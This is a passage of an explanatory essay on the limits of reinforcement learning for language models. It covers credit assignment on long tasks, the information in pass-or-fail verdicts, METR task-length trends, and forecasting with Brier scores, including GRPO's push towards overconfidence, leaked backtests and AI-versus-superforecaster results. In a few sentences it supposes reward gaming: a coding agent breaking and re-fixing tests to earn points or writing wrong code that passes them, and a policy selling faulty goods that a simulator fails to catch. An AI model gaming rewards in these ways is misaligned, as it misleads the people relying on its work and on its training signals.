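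The law applies to decisions that come up once per episode. Habits take far fewer episodes to judge. If the agent chooses at every step whether to check its work, and each check adds D, the total effect is TD and the number of episodes needed falls to 8v/(TD²), so the total number of steps doesn't depend on T. Neural networks generalize across similar situations, so much of what an agent learns probably lies between one-time decisions and habits.

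Tasks in which every step must succeed can be worse than the law implies. A policy that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task in 37 percent of attempts, but a 1,000-step task in only about one in 23,000. With a pass-or-fail reward, the policy learns nothing until its first success.

### At most one bit

Information theory sets another limit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A more predictable answer carries less. If a share p of attempts pass, an error-free verdict carries on average

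H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) uses this formula to argue for training on tasks that the policy passes about half the time. Random errors reduce the information further. If the verifier flips a share e of its verdicts, the remaining information is the entropy of the verdicts it gives, errors included, minus H(e).

| Attempts that are right | Bits per verdict, no flips | Bits per verdict, 20% flipped |
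|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 12.5% | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

On hard tasks, noise destroys a larger share of the information in verdicts. Flipping a fifth of verdicts leaves 28 percent of the information when half of attempts are right, but only about 15 percent when one in a hundred is right.

In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares such verdicts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11, and for most of training, context reduces it further to about 3. Reasoning models at the time wrote more than 10,000 tokens before they received a verdict, so they got less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that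 take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt needs a million tokens. Training on tasks of that length would provide roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining.

These figures are upper limits, and Ord acknowledges that a model may learn much less from either method. A graded score can also carry more than one bit. The main objection, which Ord also raises, is that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of very little use.

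How much this objection matters depends on what the model still has to learn. Ten bits are enough to pick one strategy out of 1,024. If the right one is among those the model already uses, training could in principle find it with ten verdicts, each equally likely to be a pass or a fail, which would take 10 million tokens at Ord's rate. Qwen's shift towards writing Python was a change of this kind. Learning the capitals of 195 countries from pass-or-fail verdicts would take more than 1,000 bits, or more than a billion tokens, although one page of text lists them all.

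Ord therefore expects reinforcement learning to produce deep ability in the areas companies train on, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that pretraining brought. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning typically improves a model as much as letting it use 100 times as much computing when it answers. The information argument doesn't explain that ratio. If each bit of information took a million times as much computing to learn, progress would require more computing at every stage, but returns would not have to diminish any faster.

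### Long computation and calendar delay

Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who warns that a model would improve slowly if each project took a month and yielded only one bit of information. That is true if the projects run one at a time. A company that ran 10,000 projects at once could collect up to 10,000 bits a month, and faster machines could shorten each project if all of its time were spent on computation.

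Neither option helps if the agent has to wait a month to see whether customers renew their subscriptions. Running more projects makes each round of learning more accurate, but a year still has only 12 rounds in which the policy can act, see the result and try something different. If the result takes a year, a decade allows only ten rounds, whatever the budget. *Rate or Fate?* used 1,410 updates to train a small model on Python problems, which would have taken 1,410 years with a year's wait before each update.

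Starting a new batch of attempts every day would help a little. After the first year, verdicts would arrive daily, but each would apply to a policy a year out of date. If a correction caused a new problem, nobody would find out for another year. Wang and colleagues show that Q-learning can learn from attempts made by an older policy, so old records still have some use, but they contain little evidence about behaviour the current policy has only recently adopted.

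### Rewards for intermediate steps

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task agents, observes that a single final reward becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer, and that this has made step-level feedback the field's central technical problem. The simplest remedy is to check each step.

Wang, Shen and colleagues compared two rewards for a small model that had to find paths through a network of 100 points. The first gave 1 at the end if the whole path was valid. The second gave 1 for reaching the target and subtracted 1 for every move between unconnected points. With only the final reward, Q-learning gave biased estimates of what each move was worth. It could overvalue an illegal jump to a point near the target because that point had a high value. The second reward removed this bias.

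This worked because the map determines which moves are legal. In most long tasks, a step reward is a proxy and can introduce its own bias. A coding agent that earns a point whenever a failing test starts to pass could break and repair the same test repeatedly. Deducting a point whenever a test goes back to failing removes this incentive, because the points then add up to the change in the number of passing tests. But the agent could still write incorrect code that passes the tests.

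Other methods divide up the final reward without adding checks. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent periodically summarises its work and cites the turns it considers critical. The method compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts at the same task, then strengthens the update for the turns that seem to have mattered. On difficult search and research questions, it outperformed the strongest alternatives tested. However, the agent may be wrong about why it succeeded, and the comparison with failed attempts only partly guards against this.

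Finer credit is also noisier, because fewer attempts provide evidence about each step. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole attempt with credit for single steps, and weights the two by how improbable the policy found its own words at each step. With models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, this method had the highest average success rates of those compared on simulated household tasks and online shopping. Credit-assignment methods like this one make better use of the reward but cannot add information to it. As *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) notes of earlier work, they mainly redistribute a reward that comes from outside.

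### Learned value estimates

A value estimate predicts the final result from the current position. The change in the estimate after a step can serve as that step's reward, as in TD-Gammon. If the estimates were exact, this would remove the variation from all the other decisions, reducing the variance from Tv to v. The number of episodes needed would no longer grow with T, and total work would grow as T instead of T². The example with 1,000 decisions would need 32 episodes per option instead of 32,000.

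According to *GraphHCA* (2026), training a separate network to estimate values takes a lot of compute for large language models and is especially difficult when rewards are sparse. That network has to learn from the same few rewards as the policy. *GraphHCA* instead credits a step by comparing the policy's chance of success before and after it. If finding a key raises the chance of opening a safe from 40 to 60 percent, the ratio of the new chance to the old is 1.5, and the step earns credit.

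Any error in these estimates biases the reward. An estimate that is too high for one kind of position rewards every step leading there, even if the final verdicts are perfect. Real results can eventually correct the estimate, but only if the policy keeps finishing tasks from such positions.

### Short tasks first

A curriculum starts with short tasks and lengthens them as the policy improves. A policy that completes each stage of a task 90 percent of the time finishes 50 stages in a row in about 0.5 percent of attempts, but five in a row in 59 percent. The five-stage attempts take a tenth as much computation, and each verdict provides about 21 times as much information, so the same amount of computation yields about 200 times as many bits. The results of *Absolute Zero*, in which a model's puzzles had to become harder as it improved, are consistent with this arithmetic, although those puzzles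 were short.

Once the policy completes each stage 98.6 percent of the time, it finishes all 50 stages in half of its attempts. It also passes 93 percent of the five-stage tasks, so each pass-or-fail result on those tasks provides only about a third of a bit of information, and training should move to longer tasks. Short tasks bias training because they leave out later consequences. An agent trained on coding tasks that last an afternoon gains no reward for making its code easy to change next month, and may learn shortcuts that it then has to unlearn.

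### Simulators and early proxies

A simulator lets an agent practise without waiting for real outcomes, as it does for poker programs. In a simulated shop, for example, the agent doesn't have to wait for deliveries. For slow real-world processes, the simulator must also predict what would have happened, and its mistakes are persistent errors. The policy may learn to sell faulty goods if simulated customers never return them. The shopping and household results above came from tests in the same kind of environment as the training, so they don't show how well the skills would transfer to real shops or homes.

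An early measurement can also shorten the wait. A blood test after a month would allow 12 rounds of diet trials a year instead of one. But the policy would learn to recommend diets that improve blood test results, which may or may not improve health over several years.

### Week-long tasks in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task at which a model fails half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95 percent interval for the second figure was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks hard enough for the model.

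Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in those times could shift the estimated task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

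Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. If training followed the T² law, the work needed would grow a hundredfold a year. Companies starting from a low level could keep that up only briefly. The continuing trend therefore suggests that agents mostly learn reusable habits, or that companies have found ways to give credit before a task ends. It could also reflect better pretraining, and companies publish too little about their methods to separate these explanations.

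Agents do less well on the work that researchers actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company's system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimates of how often agents finish without human help:

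| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of work, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46 percent would fall to 21 percent. It fell only to 35 percent, so length explains only part of the failures. The kind of work also made a large difference, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing code to run finished models for users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, and this would affect both comparisons.

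Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in practice. Naam finds that task lengths extrapolated from METR's data at an 80 percent success rate are 33 times those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The exact ratios depend on converting a general capability index into task lengths, and some of the assigned tasks may have been impossible. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by measurement error alone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, likewise finds that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

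All these task lengths are measured in human working hours. An agent may finish a week's work much sooner, and its training can run many attempts in parallel, so the results are evidence about long chains of decisions, not about long waits in calendar time. They show that getting a reward only at the end has not prevented rapid progress on tasks with a clear final check, up to about a week of human work.

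Results differ on tasks without such a check. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none useful, though the newest models came close to the required standard. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that doesn't require a week-long chain of actions.

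## Forecasting, where outcomes are both random and late

Forecasting has very little verifier error, but its outcomes depend partly on luck and can arrive late. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 70 percent chance of winning, the vote count will show who won, and few tasks outside games end in such a clear result. That one result does little to show whether the forecast was good, because a candidate with a 70 percent chance still loses three times in ten. The result may also take months or years to arrive.

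### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score. If p is the forecast and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't,

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. If the true chance is q, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so the honest probability gets the best average score. If the penalty were instead the distance between p and y, an honest forecast of 70 percent would have an average penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 100 percent only 0.30, so a policy would learn to exaggerate. Counting correct calls wouldn't reward honesty either, because forecasts of 51 and 99 percent would count the same.

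The reward for honesty is small, however. When the true chance is 70 percent, a forecast of 70 percent averages 0.2100 and a forecast of 75 percent averages 0.2125, a difference of 0.0025. On a single question, the 75 percent forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70 percent of the time. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.046, so for the average difference to be two standard errors,

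n = (2 × 0.0458/0.0025)² ≈ 1,300 independent questions

In general, detecting an error of size d takes 16q(1 − q)/d² questions. Detecting an error of 10 percentage points takes about 340 questions, and an error of one point takes about 34,000. The forecasting platform Metaculus scored 297 questions in its tournament for AI systems in the first four months of 2026. At that rate, telling a 70 percent probability from a 75 percent one would take about a year and a half.

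*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) points out that *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, an early study in which a group of language models rivalled a human crowd, used only 30 questions. By the same formula, 30 questions are enough to reliably detect a forecaster's error only if it is about 33 points or more.

### How GRPO turns luck into overconfidence

When a policy makes several forecasts for one question, they are all scored against the same outcome. If the event happens, the highest forecast in the group gets the highest reward, and if it doesn't, the lowest forecast does. The policy can learn the right probability only from how much each forecast gains or loses. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that GRPO distorts these amounts when it divides them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

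For example, a group might contain two forecasts, 70 and 75 percent, for an event with a true chance of 70 percent. With the negative Brier score as the reward, the higher forecast scores 0.014 above the group's average if the event happens and 0.036 below it if it doesn't. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, its average advantage is about −0.001, which pushes forecasts slightly back towards 70 percent.

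The group's standard deviation is also 0.014 when the event happens and 0.036 when it doesn't, so when GRPO divides by it, the two advantages become +1 and −1. Their weighted average is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, which pushes the forecast strongly towards 75 percent. Comparing 80 with 85 percent also gives +0.4, as does every later pair, so the forecast keeps rising until it reaches the highest number allowed.

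Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true chance. The policy was a table of probabilities, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome, another score that is best on average for honest forecasts. Trained with GRPO, the policy learned to forecast 99 percent for every category with a true chance above one half and 1 percent for every category below.

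They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of one gene and measured whether a pattern of activity in other genes changed strongly. They compared GRPO with two algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward and uses that prediction as the baseline, while REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses the average reward of the other answers in the group.

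| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulated questions | Calibration error, gene experiments | Right calls, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 23.9 points | 29.2 points | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.2 | 3.6 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.2 | 4.0 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.5 | 3.8 | 67% |

The calibration error is the average gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened. Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, removed almost all of the excess error. Clipping made no difference. The share of forecasts on the correct side of 50 percent barely changed, so that measure alone would not have revealed the problem. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that the Brier score produces the same bias in GRPO's advantages, but they did not train a model with it.

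### Training on resolved questions

The gene experiments are a convenient case because their results already existed. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 6,000 of them, 16 times over, then tested it on about 1,400 questions about genes it had not seen in training. The trained model was right 68 percent of the time. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, since half of the results were positive. The untrained model also did better than chance, so not all of the trained model's margin over chance came from training.

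Questions about world events are harder to reuse, because the answer to one can reveal the answer to another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a policy that trains on who won an election and then has to predict who will win the primaries. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but the policy has then always been trained on events from just before each question, so it gets training only in short-range forecasting. Paleka and colleagues noted in 2025 that the best AI forecasters had mostly used existing models without any training specific to forecasting.

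That had begun to change by July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes an early ranking from that month in which three entries from the company Torchcast led. Torchcast combines commercial models with ones it has trained, and it uses several agents to gather evidence for each question. The ranking can't show how much the training helped and how much the evidence gathering did.

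Better general models and better research explain much of the progress elsewhere. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, and the bot that reasoned more won in every pair. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus also estimated that a good research program around a model is worth about nine months of model progress.

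### Leaked answers, copied forecasts and shared luck

To avoid waiting for events, researchers often use backtests, in which they ask a model about past events it supposedly doesn't know about. The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", written in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known in 2025, it must be no. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one dataset and at least 10 percent in another.

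Search engines leak answers too. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to pages from before that month. The search returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the prize. A search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the pandemic prominently featured the city's virology institute, probably because the search engine's ranking reflected the institute's later importance.

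Live tournaments prevent such leaks, but a model can still copy human forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. A system that copies prices can match the market without any forecasting ability. Metaculus therefore hides its professionals' forecasts from the bots, and Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a system improves on the crowd.

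The outcomes of different questions can also be correlated. Many political questions for 2025 depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election, so a forecaster who treated one candidate's victory as certain had roughly an even chance of scoring very well on all of them. When many systems compete, the top place may go to one that made such a bet and won. Correlation reduces the evidence the questions provide, as it does with judges who share mistakes. If the differences between two forecasters' scores had an average correlation of just 0.01 across questions, 1,300 questions would provide only as much evidence as about 93 independent ones.

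Finally, the Brier score gives little weight to rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but assigns 50 percent to the rest scores about 0.125. Another who knows only how often the rare events happen, but scores 0.15 on the even-odds questions, gets a better overall score of about 0.10. Training on this score would therefore give a policy little reward for getting better at predicting unlikely disasters.

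### Bots and professionals in 2026

The Metaculus tournaments are the best live comparison. A team of the ten best bots competes with ten professional forecasters whom Metaculus chose for their records. In spring 2026, Metaculus picked the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not help a bot get onto the team. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it)

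Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season. The last column converts it into a ratio of probabilities.

| Season | Bots' score | Bots' probability for the outcome, relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
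| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The professionals still scored higher in summer, but the difference is far from significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either side could be modestly better. Individually, professionals did better than bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

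ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms.

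But the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating normally make them more accurate. It also cites a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market and relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put its probability at 100 percent, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was lower still. This is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgment, because a forecast of 100 percent scores better than one of 92 percent whenever the event happens.

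Open competitions have also been close. Humans took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20 bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. Each cup has about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on the rankings.

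In late 2026, the best AI systems are roughly level with top humans on questions that resolve within months. Less is known about other kinds of questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experts still rate AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. In the summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous math problems, during 2026. AI solved one by November. One such miss could be bad luck, but Alexander notes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

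Long-range questions have no results to learn from yet. One AI system put the chance that the rate of colds in the US will halve by 2040 at 7 percent, another at 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster at 5 to 10 percent. The estimates are similar, but nobody will know for years whether they are right.

### How much uncertainty is irreducible?

If top human forecasters already know nearly everything that can be known about future events, AI will level off just above them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict such a plateau for geopolitical events such as elections. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves agrees about forecasting but expects AI to far surpass people at most other things. Reeves compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather and expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at them in the next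 couple of years.

Reeves's evidence is a 2010 study of forecasts for American football games, baseball games and film revenues. Prediction markets had errors only 3 percent smaller than a simple statistical model's for sports, and 6 percent smaller for films. Sports leagues try to keep games even, which might hide the value of better forecasts, so Reeves and colleagues also examined football games between teams with winning records and teams with losing records. In those games, the best market's root-mean-square error in predicting the points margin was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for a model that used only home advantage and past results.

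This shows that markets added little to the simple model, but not how much a better forecaster could add, since the markets and the model may have missed the same information. Suppose polls give 100 candidates a 70 percent chance each. A forecaster who knows only the polls gives each candidate 70 percent, is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A forecaster with better information might see that half the candidates have a 90 percent chance and half have a 50 percent chance. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.17. So 0.21 was the limit only for forecasters who relied on the polls. Close agreement among existing methods doesn't establish a ceiling on performance, and neither does a narrow spread of game ratings.

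Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026) that world events are also more predictable than sports. Markets in the sports data improved on a constant forecast of 50 percent by 0.04 Brier points, whereas Metaculus professionals improve on it by 0.13. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved as no, so always answering 33 percent would gain 0.03 of the professionals' 0.13. The remaining 0.10 is still more than twice the figure for sports, but may partly reflect a larger share of questions with obvious answers.

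To estimate how much room is left, Alexander uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. Samotsvety, perhaps the best human team, scores 40 to 50. Alexander then makes three comparisons:

- If AI improves on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models, it will reach 56.
- If it improves on Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety improved on ordinary professionals, it will reach 65.
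- The best chess programs can give a top human a head start of more than two pawns. If human forecasters are about as far from perfect play as this implies for chess players, AI could reach 85.

Alexander puts the chance that AI goes far beyond top humans at about 70 percent, and acknowledges that the conversions are rough and were partly done by AI. The comparisons with Samotsvety and chess both depend on Samotsvety's score. The team's own account of its record gives 50, but a reviewer suggested that 40 was more realistic. With a score of 40, the team's lead over professionals shrinks from 15 points to 5, and the estimate of 65 falls to 45. The chess estimate adds about three times that lead, so its margin falls from 45 points to 15. There is also no clear reason why the gap between human and perfect play should be similar in chess, which has no randomness, and in world events.

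The two sides disagree less about the next few years than these scores suggest. Alexander calculates that when a market stands at 50 percent and the event later happens, AI at the three levels would have given it average probabilities of 54, 56 or 62 percent. Even a calibrated forecaster who averages 54 percent on such events, which Reeves might call slightly superhuman, typically differs from the market by about 14 points in either direction. That difference would be useful to anyone making a decision, and about 190 independent questions with market prices near 50 percent would be enough to detect it.

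The bots' score rose by one point between spring and summer 2026, plus or minus about 7, which is consistent with both a plateau and continued rapid progress. Alexander expects a decisive answer within two years. If AI clearly beats both markets and professionals, Reeves will be wrong about the near term. A plateau at the human level would be harder to interpret, because systems that start from market prices could stall there even if better forecasts were possible.

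If we could replay history, we could measure the irreducible part directly. The Forecasting Research Institute is doing something similar with *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations, mainly to test forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can load the same saved position many times and count how often each outcome follows, so they can estimate its true chance without waiting years for a single result. They can then measure how close a forecaster comes to the limit in *Freeciv*, but they can't use this method to find the limit for elections or wars.

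## Progress that does not depend on a good reward

AI forecasters caught up with professionals largely through better general models and better research, with little training on the outcomes of past questions. Their record suggests that an ability can improve even when a poor reward limits reinforcement learning, because a model may also gain that ability by imitating people, learning to predict text, or picking up useful habits from other tasks.

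### How an imitator can beat its teachers

A model that learns by copying people might seem unable to do better than they do. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, argues that it can, most simply because people's individual mistakes cancel out. In a simplified version of the argument, each person's answer to a question is

truth + shared error + individual error

Suppose homeowners estimate how many weeks a kitchen renovation will take. Their estimates are too low by 3 weeks on average, and their individual errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 4 weeks. A typical homeowner is then off by √(3² + 4²) = 5 weeks. A model that predicts the average of 16 homeowners' answers is off by √(3² + 4²/16), or about 3.2 weeks, although nobody rewarded it for accuracy. With a million homeowners it would still be off by about 3 weeks, because averaging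 doesn't remove the optimism they share.

Chess moves can't be averaged, but a model can avoid many of the mistakes in its training games by choosing the most common move. If club players each blunder on one move in ten, at different moments, each gets through only 1.5 percent of 40-move games without a blunder. A model trained to predict their moves assigns most of the probability to sound ones, so it avoids nearly all the blunders if it always plays the most likely move. If it draws moves in proportion to their probabilities, it blunders as often as the players do. Always playing the most likely move also fails in positions where most of the players make the same mistake.

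The arithmetic is the same as in majority voting, except that the votes come from many people and can contain information the model lacks. A model can avoid individual writers' mistakes in essays or advice without any reward, but it keeps the misconceptions and fashions that most of them share.

Cunningham describes other ways an imitator can outperform the people it imitates. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. For the same reason, it will sound like an astrologer on astrology. It can also combine what different people know to answer questions that none of them could answer alone. And it may pick up regularities that people have missed. A model trained on many records of Venus's position might predict the next record better than any astronomer, but if someone asked it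 where Venus would be, it would probably give the answer a person would give.

The fourth method relies on people being able to recognise good work that they could not produce. Cunningham cites an experiment in which a model trained on people's ratings wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70 percent of the time. The human writers may have been aiming at something different, so the comparison is not quite fair. This method also needs people to judge the work, so it has the same problems as reward models.

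Removing noise and combining specialists can make a model better overall than the best single person. It would need one of the other mechanisms to beat whoever is best on each question, and in 2023 Cunningham had found no clear example of a language model doing so.

### Pretraining needs no verifier

Pretraining is imitation on a much larger scale, and the text itself provides the correct answer for each prediction. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and we check what probability it gave to the fourth. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(probability) over all the tokens in a test text. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 50 and 10 percent, its loss is (0.69 + 2.30)/2, or about 1.50. A lower loss means better prediction, and calculating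 it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the text is good.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The typical probability that a model gave to the actual next token therefore grew by a factor of about 1.02 a year before the change and 1.17 a year after it.

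The faster pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects the faster pace is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the sample is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change can raise the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well.

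Even when loss really falls, the effect on open-ended work is uncertain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. On this view, better pretraining should also improve a model's essays and research plans, which nobody can reward well.

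An average over tokens does not show what the model has learned, however. Suppose one token in a hundred settles an important decision, such as which experiment to run. If the probability of the right choice rises from 10 to 50 percent, the average loss falls by ln(5)/100, or about 0.016. If the probability of every other token rises from 90 to 91.5 percent, the average loss falls by about the same amount, even though the model may only have become better at predicting punctuation. Even in the first case, the "right" choice is only the one the writer made. OpenAI's sample consisted of code, so it provides little direct evidence about other kinds of writing.

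Loss and measured ability have not always moved together. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of the progress in that period came from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. More recently, loss has been falling faster while two general indices of capability have kept to their earlier trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

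Better pretraining can make up for part of a poor reward. With the verifier that accepts 90 percent of right attempts and 20 percent of wrong ones, a policy took four rounds of selection to go from 1 percent right attempts to 81 percent. If better pretraining starts the policy at 20 percent, it needs only two rounds to pass 80 percent.

Pretraining also depends on people's judgment of quality, because people choose and filter the text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The tests were fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice, so the ratio may differ on harder tasks.

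### What carries over from checkable tasks

Answers in mathematics and programming are easy to check, and training on them might also improve abilities that are hard to check. Checking one's work and trying another approach after a failure are useful in almost any task. The model that got better at mathematics by playing three-card poker shows that some habits carry over, at least between tasks with definite answers. But a reward for correct proofs doesn't measure whether a eulogy is moving. Transfer should therefore help most when poor work results from mistakes in reasoning, and least when the difficulty is knowing what is worth doing.

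A clean test would be to train copies of one model on mathematics or code alone, then have people compare their essays, advice and research plans with those of a copy without that training. Comparisons between commercial models are a poor substitute because companies change the pretraining data, the rewards and the amount of computation at once.

In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four measures of capability around the time reasoning models appeared. On the fourth, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, progress continued along a straight line. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. If so, the benefits of that training only partly carried over, even to an unusual kind of programming. Progress on the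 index continued anyway, which is indirect evidence that it didn't depend on rewards aimed at those conditions.

### The "growing chasm"

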